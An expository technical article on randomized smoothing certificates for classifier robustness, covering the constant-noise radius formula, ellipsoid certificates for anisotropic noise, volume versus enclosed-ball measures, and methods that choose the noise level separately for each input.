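# Anisotropic and input-dependent noise in randomized smoothing certificates

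## Randomized smoothing with one noise level for all inputs

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter that answer. The theorem assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every input. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to prove larger distances by varying the noise across input dimensions or computing it separately for each input, but some of their published guarantees were invalid.

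The guarantees are a response to adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier gives a different answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the examples of a panda photograph that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see, and a stop sign with stickers that people can still read but networks misclassify. Many defences train a network on attacks like these. Most of these defences later failed against stronger attacks, so some researchers turned to classifiers whose stability they could prove.

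### What a certificate covers

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. For an input x, g returns the class that f most often gives to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. We call σ the noise level. Noise is isotropic if its spread is the same in every direction and anisotropic if its spread differs between directions.

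A certificate at x is a proof that g gives the same class to x + δ for every perturbation δ in a stated set, called the certified region. For isotropic Gaussian noise, this region is a ball in the ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance), and its radius is the certified radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to perturbations of ℓ2 norm 1.0 can change one pixel completely, 100 pixels by a tenth of their range each, or 1,000 pixels by about 3 percent each.

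The certificate concerns only stability, so a smoothed classifier can mislabel an image and still have a large certified radius there. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least r. A certificate is sound if, up to a stated probability of failure, its region contains no input that the deployed classifier (the one that answers queries) would label differently. It is clear which classifier is deployed when all inputs share one σ, but it can be unclear when σ depends on the input.

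### The constant-noise formula

The first proofs that smoothing works gave radii smaller than they needed to be. As *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) recounts, Lecuyer and colleagues derived theirs from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues obtained a better one from Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The best possible radius came from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the top class under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g is constant within the radius

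R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.99 about 2.33. In words, the radius is half the gap between the two leading classes, measured in standard deviations, times the noise level. If one assumes the worst about the runner-up and sets p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula takes its binary form,

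R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, the radius is about 1.16 when σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99. The binary form gives no certificate when p_A is one half or less.

The formula depends on f only through these probabilities, so it applies to a network of any size or architecture and doesn't require access to the network's internals. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still presents the certificate in this form and gives this black-box property as the reason it applies to any classifier without modification.

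The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. For a fixed input x and perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian centred at x, and those of x + δ follow a Gaussian of the same shape centred at x + δ. We know only that f returns A with probability at least p_A under the first Gaussian. The certificate requires this probability to stay above one half under the second. The proof therefore considers the base classifier that, among all those with the same p_A at x, is least likely to return A under the second Gaussian.

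The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical hypothesis testing, answers this. The worst classifier assigns A to the points that are least likely under the second Gaussian relative to the first, and keeps adding points in that order until their total probability at x reaches p_A. The order depends on the ratio of the two densities at a point z, which is

exp(δᵀz/σ² + constant).

The two Gaussians differ only by a shift, so their squared terms in z cancel and the exponent is linear in z. The ratio therefore depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and the worst-case classifier splits the space along a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on x's side and B on the other. For x's side to have probability p_A, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

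Moving the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This bound is the certified radius, and it equals the distance from x to the worst-case boundary. With more than two classes, the argument uses two half-spaces with probabilities p_A and p_B, and the radius is the size of the shift at which these probabilities become equal.

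The bound is tight in the sense that, for any δ longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B has a smoothed version that changes its answer at x + δ. Certifying a larger region therefore requires more information about f or different noise. But tightness concerns the worst f, and the actual f may be far more stable. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier for which g is constant over the whole space while the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. By contrast, smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, and the formula gives the exact distance to its decision boundary for any σ. A larger σ multiplies the radius but also lowers p_A, and in the linear case the two effects cancel.

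### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification works by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first draws a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and takes the most frequent class as its guess for A. It then draws a fresh batch of 100,000 copies and counts how often f returns that class. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α, set to 0.001 in their experiments. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. The certificate is thus true except with probability at most 0.1 percent, and this probability comes from the random sampling, which an attacker cannot influence.

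Predicting a label without certifying it takes much less computation. A hundred noisy copies of the input are usually enough, and the classifier abstains if a statistical test finds that the leading class is not far enough ahead. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the classifier took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies at σ = 0.25 and abstained on 12 percent of images, compared with 1 percent with 10,000 copies. An attacker can try to force an abstention by looking for a perturbation inside the certified radius at which the top class has a probability only just above one half. The label of g is still the same there, but the sampled version will often abstain.

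On 2019 hardware, certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report that certification still usually takes tens of thousands of passes through the network per input. They reduce the computation nearly tenfold by replacing most of the sampling with an analytic calculation.

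Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the true p_A might be slightly below 1, so the lower confidence bound is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, no input can have a certified radius above roughly 3.8σ, however far it lies from any decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues round this limit to 4σ. A million samples would raise it only to about 4.35σ. In plots of certified accuracy against radius, the curve declines gently and then drops to zero at the limit.

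### Three pressures on the noise level

The ceiling is a reason to choose a large σ. For example, a point at distance 1 from a linear boundary has a true robust radius of 1 at every noise level, but with 100,000 samples, any σ below about 0.26 certifies a smaller radius.

A larger σ, however, makes images harder to classify, and the noise is already far larger than the perturbations it guards against. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14, while the radii it certifies stay below 1. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images with the same σ, but it still makes more errors as σ grows, and more often has no class with a probability above one half.

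Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) separated these two kinds of failure by running the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues at four noise levels. They do not name the dataset in their results table, but it is almost certainly CIFAR-10, because the accuracies are within about two percentage points of those that Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 and far below the 99 percent that Súkeník and colleagues reach on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table below compares their figures with the ceiling on the radius and with the certified accuracies of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

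| Noise level σ | Ceiling on radius | Correct (Súkeník) | Abstained (Súkeník) | Wrong (Súkeník) | Certified at r = 0.5 (Cohen) | Certified at r = 1.0 (Cohen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 43% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% | 34% | 22% |

Accuracy falls by 34 points between the lowest and the highest noise level, and abstentions account for about 25 of them, so part of the loss comes from the procedure. The binary form groups all other classes together, so it abstains on an image with 45 percent of the votes for the right class and 10 percent for the runner-up. Súkeník and colleagues point out that a separate estimate of p_B would recover many of these cases. The zeros in the last two columns come from the ceiling on the radius, since no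 image can reach a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.25, however confident the classifier is.

Large noise also affects some classes more than others, depending on the shape of their regions. If f assigns a class only inside a ball of radius ρ, g may never return that class. The noise has a typical length of σ√d in d dimensions, so once this exceeds ρ by enough, most noisy copies of even the central point land outside the ball. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that with c classes, the region disappears once σ exceeds ρ√c/√d. For a ball of radius 1 and two classes, they computed that it disappears at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in 50. Regions that extend to infinity in some directions do not disappear, but narrow ones recede.

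They conclude from the same theorem that if a class region fits inside the ball around the training images, no point in it can be certified at σ = 0.708 or above, whatever the dimension. But at least five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes must have regions that reach outside that ball, because Cohen and colleagues certified 41 percent of test images to radius 0.25 at σ = 1.00. Training on noisy images, many of which lie outside the ball, presumably pushes the regions outwards.

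A larger σ reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. With noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, Mohapatra and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67 percent on cats and 92 percent on automobiles at σ = 0.12. At σ = 1.00, accuracy was 22 percent on cats and 68 percent on ships, by then the best class. They also averaged the certified radius over all test images, counting wrong answers as zero. This average rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.50, then fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.00 because the networks misclassified more images. The average radius of the correctly classified images kept growing throughout, from 0.34 to 1.80.

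No single σ satisfies all of this, and the best compromise differs between inputs. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) argue for choosing σ separately for each input, using the example of three points on the same side of a decision boundary. The point farthest from the boundary could tolerate more noise, which would give it a larger certified radius. For a nearer point, the usual σ gives the right class but a small margin. For a point very close to the boundary, the same σ gives the wrong class.

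### Two ways to vary the noise

"Varying the noise" can mean two things, which affect the proof very differently. The noise can be anisotropic, with a larger spread in some dimensions (such as pixels) than in others, but the same pattern for every input. It can also depend on the input, so that σ becomes a function σ(x), while remaining isotropic at each input. Some methods do both.

The same argument works for fixed anisotropic noise, and only the shape of the certified region changes. If every input receives Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix Σ, the distributions at x and x + δ differ only by a shift. The squared terms therefore cancel, the ratio of densities becomes exp(δᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant), and the worst-case classifier is still a half-space, though its boundary is usually no longer perpendicular to δ.

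Input-dependent noise breaks the cancellation. Suppose the noise level is σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x + δ. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the density ratio is then

‖z − x‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x − δ‖²/(2σ₁²),

and the terms in ‖z‖² disappear only if σ₀ = σ₁. When they remain, the surfaces of equal ratio are spheres instead of planes. Súkeník and colleagues proved that the worst-case classifier then gives the competing class to the inside of a ball if σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, and to everything outside a ball if σ₁ is larger. The constant-noise formula measures the distance to a flat boundary, and for this classifier there is none.

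## Fixed noise that differs between dimensions

Fixed anisotropic noise has the same covariance matrix Σ for every input, so the worst-case boundary stays flat. Its certificate is therefore as exact as the constant-noise formula, but covers an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The certificate is sound without any further condition because the deployed classifier draws its noise from the same distribution whether or not an attacker has perturbed the input. Comparing an ellipsoid with a ball is harder, as is determining whether a noise pattern chosen in advance helps.

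### The ellipsoid certificate

The shortest proof changes the units of the input. Suppose the noise levels in the d input dimensions are σ₁, …, σ_d, and let S be the diagonal matrix with these numbers on its diagonal, so that Σ = S². Noise with covariance Σ is then Sη, where η is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Now measure each coordinate in units of its own noise level, so that x becomes u = S⁻¹x, and define a new base classifier f̃(u) = f(Su), which converts back to the original units before classifying. Then

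f(x + Sη) = f̃(u + η).

Smoothing f with anisotropic noise at x is therefore the same as smoothing f̃ with isotropic noise at u, and the class probabilities are equal. The constant-noise formula holds for any base classifier, so it holds for f̃ with σ = 1. The smoothed version of f̃ keeps its answer under every shift of u shorter than

r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

A perturbation δ of x shifts u by S⁻¹δ. In the original units, g is therefore constant for every δ with

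(δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)² < r², or √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < r.

This region is an ellipsoid with half-axis σᵢr in dimension i, so it extends furthest where the noise is strongest. The change of units is reversible, so the bound remains tight. For any δ outside the ellipsoid, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes under δ.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for every kind of noise that already has an isotropic certificate. Its method, UCAN, multiplies the noise by an invertible matrix S, and the certified region becomes the set of δ for which S⁻¹δ lies in the original certified region. The table gives some of the paper's cases in binary form, where δ/σ means each coordinate of δ divided by its own scale. The bounds in different rows are not comparable because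 the unscaled noises have different spreads.

| Noise before scaling | Norm | Certified region | Bound at p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ℓ2 | ‖δ/σ‖₂ ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A) | 1.28 |
| Gaussian | ℓ∞ | ‖δ/σ‖∞ ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√d | 0.023 for d = 3,072 |
| Laplace | ℓ1 | ‖δ/σ‖₁ ≤ −log(2(1 − p_A)) | 1.61 |
| Uniform on a cube | ℓ1 | ‖δ/σ‖₁ ≤ 2p_A − 1 | 0.80 |

S can also be a full matrix, which gives an ellipsoid whose axes can point in any direction. *RANCER* (Rumezhak, 2023) worked out this extension and tested it on CIFAR-10. But an ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, so a full matrix would have about 23 billion entries, and most work uses one noise level per dimension.

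### The Lipschitz argument

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derives the same ellipsoid by bounding how fast the class probabilities can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved, measured in any chosen norm. Suppose a classifier gives each class an L-Lipschitz score and returns the class with the highest one. A perturbation δ changes each score by at most L‖δ‖, so it reduces the top class's lead over any other class by at most 2L‖δ‖. The top class therefore stays ahead while ‖δ‖ is less than the gap between the two highest scores divided by 2L.

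A useful value of L is hard to find for an ordinary network, but smoothing provides one. Eiras and colleagues prove that L = 1 when the score of a class is Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the class's probability under the noise, and the size of a perturbation δ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Let u be a vector of length 1, and move x in the direction Su, which has length 1 in the new norm. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that p changes at the rate E[f_c(x + Sη) uᵀη], where f_c is 1 if f returns the class and 0 otherwise. Among all base classifiers with the same p, this rate is largest for the one that returns the class exactly where uᵀη is largest, which is the half-space uᵀη ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p). For that classifier, the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the score rises at a rate of at most 1. The general rule with L = 1 then gives the ellipsoid,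 and the extreme case is a half-space, as in the Neyman–Pearson proof.

The argument is even simpler for uniform noise. If the noise in dimension i is uniform between −λᵢ and λᵢ, the noisy copies of x fill a box around it. A small step in dimension i adds a thin slice at one face of the box and removes one at the opposite face. Each slice makes up a share of the box equal to the step divided by 2λᵢ, so no class probability can change by more than that. The probabilities are therefore ½-Lipschitz when the length of δ is the sum of the |δᵢ|/λᵢ, and the certified region is

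|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d ≤ p_A − p_B.

This shape is a generalized cross-polytope, which is a stretched diamond in two dimensions and a stretched octahedron in three. Its corners on axis i are at distance λᵢ(p_A − p_B) from the centre.

For Gaussian and uniform noise, a change of units gives no tighter certificates than Lipschitz bounds, although Hong and colleagues argue that its certificates are tighter. The Gaussian ellipsoids are identical, and with p_B = 1 − p_A the bound for uniform noise becomes 2p_A − 1, as in the table. Eiras and colleagues credit two 2020 papers, by Fischer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, with similar Gaussian results, obtained by extending the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The Lipschitz argument also covers some noise that no change of units can make isotropic, such as a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances, but with a looser bound.

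### Noise with a non-zero mean

The noise can also have a nonzero mean μ. The smoothed classifier then gives at x the answer it would give at x + μ with zero-mean noise. Its decision regions move by −μ without changing size or shape, so the certificate keeps its form and only the probabilities in it change. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, note that a suitable mean can raise p_A and so enlarge the radius.

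If μ is the same for every input, it can increase the certified radii of one class while reducing those of another. Suppose the boundary between classes A and B is flat, the noise has σ = 0.5, and a point lies 0.3 inside A. The point has p_A = 0.73 and a certified radius of 0.3. If μ has length 0.2 and points directly away from B, p_A rises to 0.84 and the radius to 0.5. But every point of B loses 0.2 of its radius, and those within 0.2 of the boundary now receive the wrong label. A fixed μ adds the same image to every input, and a network trained with it could presumably learn to undo the shift. Hong and Hong instead compute the mean and variances separately for each input, which makes the noise input-dependent.

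### Nearest adversary or volume

Suppose an input has two dimensions with noise levels 0.25 and 1, so Σ = diag(0.25², 1²), and p_A = 0.9. The binary form gives r = Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, so the certified ellipse has half-axes of about 0.32 and 1.28. The ellipse contains a perturbation of length 1 along the second axis but not one of length 0.4 along the first.

There are two common ways to reduce such a region to one number. The first is the radius of the largest ball inside it, which is r times the smallest noise level, here 0.32. The second is the proxy radius of Eiras and colleagues, r times the geometric mean of the noise levels:

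R̃ = r(σ₁σ₂…σ_d)^(1/d).

Here R̃ is 1.28 × √(0.25 × 1) ≈ 0.64, the radius of a circle with the same area as the ellipse. In d dimensions, the volume of the ellipsoid is R̃^d times a constant that depends only on d. Hong and colleagues call the same quantity the "alternative Lebesgue measure". For isotropic noise, both numbers equal the certified radius.

Isotropic noise at σ = 0.5 with the same p_A would certify a circle of radius 0.64. The circle and the ellipse have equal areas, but neither contains the other. Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's, so neither is superior here. An ellipsoid contains a ball with the same center exactly when the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid is at least as large.

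The enclosed ball is the right measure against an attacker who can add any perturbation up to a given ℓ2 length, because that attacker can perturb the input along the shortest half-axis. In high dimensions, the proxy radius barely depends on the length of that axis. If the smallest of the 3,072 noise levels for a CIFAR-10 image falls to a hundredth of its value while r stays the same, the proxy radius falls by 0.15 percent and the radius of the enclosed ball by 99 percent.

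Comparing volumes can also make small differences look enormous. In 3,072 dimensions, increasing the proxy radius by 1 percent multiplies the volume by 1.01 to the power 3,072, or about 2 × 10¹³. A gain of many orders of magnitude in volume may therefore be a small gain per dimension, and it is weak evidence about the distance to the nearest adversary. Hong and colleagues describe the proxy radius as an auxiliary measure of size and not as a formal guarantee, yet their formula for certified accuracy at a given proxy radius refers to all perturbations up to that length. The ellipse above is a counterexample, since its proxy radius is 0.64 but its certificate excludes a perturbation of length 0.4.

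The argument for measuring certificates by volume is that a ball's radius reflects only the worst direction. Eiras and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional dataset whose classes are separated by distance from the origin. Near one of their two example points, the decision boundary curves so that the best ellipse is almost a circle. Near the other, a much longer ellipse fits, and a circle that stops at the closest part of the boundary misses most of the safe region.

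Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, call volume "the natural scalar measure" for anisotropic regions. They also point out that a ball covers very little of a high-dimensional input space. With a fixed σ, the certified radius has an upper limit that does not grow with the dimension, while the volume of a ball of fixed radius shrinks faster than exponentially as the dimension increases. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 fills less than 10⁻³⁴⁶⁵ of the cube of possible images.

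Their own method projects each input onto the subspace of directions in which the training images vary most, and adds noise only there. The classifier ignores all other directions, so its certified region is a cylinder that extends without limit along them. They report volumes many orders of magnitude above those of earlier methods, even when counting only the part of the cylinder inside the cube of possible images. Within the subspace, the region is still an ordinary ball of radius R, so the largest ball that fits in the cylinder also has radius R.

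The cylinder's extra volume rules out real attacks that use only directions that contribute nothing to accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Pfrommer and colleagues found that classifiers without the projection were vulnerable to these attacks. Volume is informative when, as here, there is reason to think that attackers would use the long directions.

### Patterns for a whole dataset

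UCAN includes two ways to choose a fixed noise pattern. The simpler, which Hong and colleagues call pattern-wise noise, assumes that the centre of a picture matters more than its edges. The noise level at a pixel with coordinates (a, b), measured from the centre, is

σ(a, b) = κ‖(a, b)‖² + ι,

where ι is the noise level at the centre and κ controls how fast it rises outwards. Different norms give diamond-shaped, round or square patterns.

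The other, dataset-wise noise, learns the pattern. A small network with a constant input outputs a noise level and a mean for every pixel, and is trained together with the classifier. The loss is the classification error on noisy images plus a term that favours more noise. That term uses the average noise level to get a larger volume, or the smallest noise level to get a larger ball. After training, the pattern is the same for every input, so the ellipsoid certificate applies directly.

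Hong and colleagues compared both patterns with isotropic noise at σ = 1, rescaling the pattern-wise noise so that its σ also averaged about 1. Under the enclosed-ball measure, the pattern-wise noise raised certified accuracy slightly on MNIST and lowered it on CIFAR-10, while the dataset-wise noise improved it modestly. Both patterns did better under the proxy-radius measure. There, the dataset-wise noise improved results greatly on MNIST, where proxy radii reached 6, and both patterns improved them moderately on ImageNet.

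With 100,000 samples, isotropic noise at σ = 1 cannot certify a radius above 3.8. A proxy radius of 6 therefore requires a geometric mean noise level of at least 1.57. On MNIST's 784 pixels, that proxy radius corresponds to a volume more than 10¹⁵⁰ times the largest that the isotropic noise can certify. Handwritten digits are in the middle of the frame, so strong noise at the edges probably reduces accuracy only slightly. The proxy radius does not measure the distance to the nearest uncertified perturbation.

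An example shows why the enclosed ball is so much harder to enlarge than the proxy radius. When the square pattern with κ = ι and coordinates from −1 to 1 is scaled to an average of 1, its noise level is 0.67 at the centre and 1.33 at the edges, with a geometric mean of 0.98. At the same p_A, its proxy radius is 2 percent smaller than that of isotropic noise at σ = 1, and its enclosed ball is a third smaller. Where isotropic noise has p_A = 0.9, the pattern needs a p_A of about 0.973 to certify an equally large ball. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so no pattern with an average of 1 can beat isotropic noise at σ = 1 on either measure unless it raises p_A.

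Comparing the pattern with weaker isotropic noise leads to a similar conclusion. Let s be the smallest noise level in the pattern. The anisotropic noise is the sum of isotropic noise at level s and independent extra noise in the other dimensions. The constant-noise formula allows a random base classifier, so the extra noise can be treated as part of f, and the formula at σ = s gives exactly the enclosed ball. Extra noise therefore enlarges the ball only if it makes the correct class more likely. It may do so by hiding misleading detail, but noise usually makes the correct class less likely.

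A single pattern also has to suit every input. In Hong and colleagues' examples, the learned pattern puts less noise on the important area of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, where objects appear in many positions, the network seems to have found no such area. Eiras and colleagues warn that a fixed anisotropic pattern could "severely underperform" isotropic noise, because an ellipse that suits one point may cross the decision boundary when placed around another. Their main method therefore fits a separate ellipsoid to each input, and UCAN also has a per-input variant.

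A fixed pattern is easier to justify if it follows from what an attacker can change. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, studied language models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. A remote attacker can set some features of the traffic, such as packet sizes and port numbers, but not the server's replies. Li added noise only to the features the attacker directly controls, 14 of them in the dataset CIC-IDS-2018. The certificate covers changes to these features alone, so its region has zero volume in the full input space and contains no ball of positive radius, although it covers the attacks in question.

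On CIC-IDS-2018, the share of abstentions fell from 68 percent with isotropic noise to 8 percent with noise only in the features the attacker controls, and certified accuracy rose by up to 72 points. But Li had trained the models only on the second kind of noise, not on isotropic noise. Compared with models trained on isotropic noise, the gain was 4 to 19 points. Adding noise to a random set of equally many features changed the results by at most 2 points on average. The choice of features therefore determines which attacks the certificate covers, but most of the accuracy gain comes from using the same noise in training and certification.

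### A different pattern for each output

Some models make many predictions from one input, such as a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a picture. Each label depends mostly on nearby pixels. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) divides the picture into a grid and uses a different anisotropic noise pattern for the labels in each cell. The noise is weak in and around the cell and stronger further away. Each pattern is the same for every picture, so each label has its own valid ellipsoid certificate.

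Combining these ellipsoids gives a stronger guarantee for a model with several outputs, because the attacker must use the same perturbation against all of them. Suppose a model has two inputs and two outputs. The first output has noise levels 0.25 and 1, the second has 1 and 0.25, and both have p_A = 0.9. The largest ball inside each ellipse has radius 0.32, and certifying the outputs separately guarantees nothing beyond that distance. But because the ellipses are narrow in different directions, a perturbation must have a length of at least 0.44 to leave both. At least one of the two outputs is therefore certain to stay unchanged for perturbations of length between 0.32 and 0.44. Isotropic noise offers no such gain, because a perturbation longer than both certified radii leaves both balls whatever its direction.

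For larger models, Schuchardt and colleagues express the attack as an optimization problem. Let b_d be the squared change to input dimension d, and let s_d be the noise level there for a given output. The attacker can threaten this output only if the sum of b_d/s_d² reaches (Φ⁻¹(p_A))², while the sum of all b_d may not exceed ε², where ε is the allowed ℓ2 length. The solver finds how many outputs are guaranteed to remain intact, however the attacker divides ε² among the dimensions. The exact problem is slow to solve because it has a yes-or-no variable for each output. To speed it up, they group inputs and outputs by grid cell and let these variables take fractional values. This relaxation can only lower the guaranteed number, so the certificate stays sound.

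They tested the method on 100 images from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with a label for every pixel. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIOU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes. Isotropic noise at σ = 0.1 gave an mIOU of 46.3 percent and an average certifiable radius of 0.24. Localized noise with σ between 0.09 and 0.2 raised the mIOU by 6.1 points and gave an average radius of 0.25.

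The gain depended on the shared budget. With noise levels between 0.15 and 1.0, counting the separately certified labels gave no guarantee beyond a distance of 0.45, three times the smallest noise level. Solving the joint problem extended that limit to 1.15. The long axes of the ellipsoids do not affect the size of the largest enclosed ball, but in the joint problem they enlarge an ordinary ℓ2 guarantee on the number of labels that stay unchanged.

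Localized noise requires many samples because each grid cell needs its own noise distribution. A 3 by 5 grid needs 15 distributions, so with 10,240 samples for each, the method ran the network on 153,600 noisy copies of each picture. Schuchardt and colleagues found that the isotropic method was usually better when given the same total number of samples. Localized noise did better only for models with an mIOU between 52.4 and 57.8 percent or above 60.8 percent.

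The advantage was clearer where the model was more local. On Citeseer, a network of linked scientific papers, a model assigns each paper a topic, mainly from its own words and those of its neighbours. The inputs are binary, so the noise adds or deletes words at random, with deletion rates that differ between five clusters of papers. Each method used 500,000 samples in total. Localized noise gave higher accuracy and larger certified radii, especially against an attacker who deletes words. In some cases accuracy rose by more than 7 points, even though each prediction under localized noise used only a fifth of the samples.

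## Choosing the noise level separately for each input, and why the usual certificate fails

The constant-noise formula does not certify a classifier that chooses σ separately for each input, because an attacker who changes the input can also change the noise level. From 2020 onwards, several groups replaced the single compromise σ with whichever σ maximized the formula's radius at each input, and reported large gains.

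### Maximizing the radius at each input

For a given base classifier, every input has its own curve of certified radius against σ. Chen, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Insta-RS*, plotted three such curves for CIFAR-10 images. The first image's radius grew as σ increased from 0.25 to 1. The second image's radius was largest at about σ = 0.85. The smoothed classifier labelled the third image correctly only when σ was below about 0.6, and its radius was largest at σ = 0.25. Any single σ used for all three images is a poor choice for at least two of them.

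The case for separate noise levels is also a matter of arithmetic. If Rᵢ(σ) is the radius that the formula gives for input i, then

average over i of max_σ Rᵢ(σ) ≥ max_σ of the average over i of Rᵢ(σ).

Choosing σ per input can never give a smaller average radius than the best single σ. It requires no retraining, and it raises the sampling limit on the radius, about 3.8σ, for images that can tolerate more noise.

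Alfarra and colleagues turn this into an optimization problem. They take the class A that the smoothed classifier returns at some starting level σ₀, and look for

σ*(x) = argmax_σ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A(x, σ)) − Φ⁻¹(p_B(x, σ))).

Since σ₀ is one of the candidates, an exact solution never has a smaller radius than σ₀ does.

Their solver is gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves σ a small step in the direction that increases the radius. Vote counts have no useful gradient, so they average the class probabilities that the network outputs for the noisy copies. The constant-noise formula holds for these averages too. In the binary form, the slope of the radius is

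dR/dσ = Φ⁻¹(p_A) + σp_A′/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)),

where p_A′ is the rate at which p_A changes with σ. The first term is the gain from a larger σ at the same confidence. The second is usually negative and reflects the confidence lost to stronger noise. At a maximum inside the allowed range, the two cancel.

The hard part is estimating p_A′, because p_A is an average over noise whose distribution itself depends on σ. One could weight the network's output on each noisy copy by the derivative of the log density, ‖ε‖²/σ³ − d/σ. But for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25, these weights have a standard deviation of about 314, while the outputs lie between 0 and 1. An estimate from a few copies would be almost pure noise. Alfarra and colleagues instead use the reparameterization trick: they write ε = σε̂, where ε̂ has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The distribution of ε̂ does not depend on σ, so the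 derivative moves inside the average:

p_A′ = E[ε̂ᵀ∇F_A(x + σε̂)],

where F_A is the probability that the network assigns to class A. Ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradient ∇F_A. Each step draws new noise, estimates the slope and updates σ. After a set number of steps, the usual certification procedure runs at the final σ with fresh samples, so a poor estimate of the slope can lead to a poor σ but does not bias the estimate of p_A.

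Some details of the procedure affect which σ it finds. The objective holds class A fixed, but the published algorithm picks the leading class again at every step, so the class can change during the ascent. Súkeník and colleagues also report that the experiments used a single noisy copy per step, which makes the slope very erratic. They report too that the search limits the estimated probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98. Under the upper limit, a confidently classified image has an estimated radius of 2.05σ in the binary form, so the search keeps raising σ until the estimated probability falls below 0.98.

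### The search in Insta-RS

Chen and colleagues' method, Insta-RS, chooses the noise level without using gradients. It considers 16 levels from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1, equally spaced in variance. One search moves up from the lowest level and another moves down from the highest. Each stops when the next step would reduce the estimated radius, and the method keeps the better of the two end points. Every estimate uses 500 noisy copies of the input. On CIFAR-10, the method took an average of 7.6 steps per image and gave an average radius of 1.087, compared with 1.085 from trying all 16 levels.

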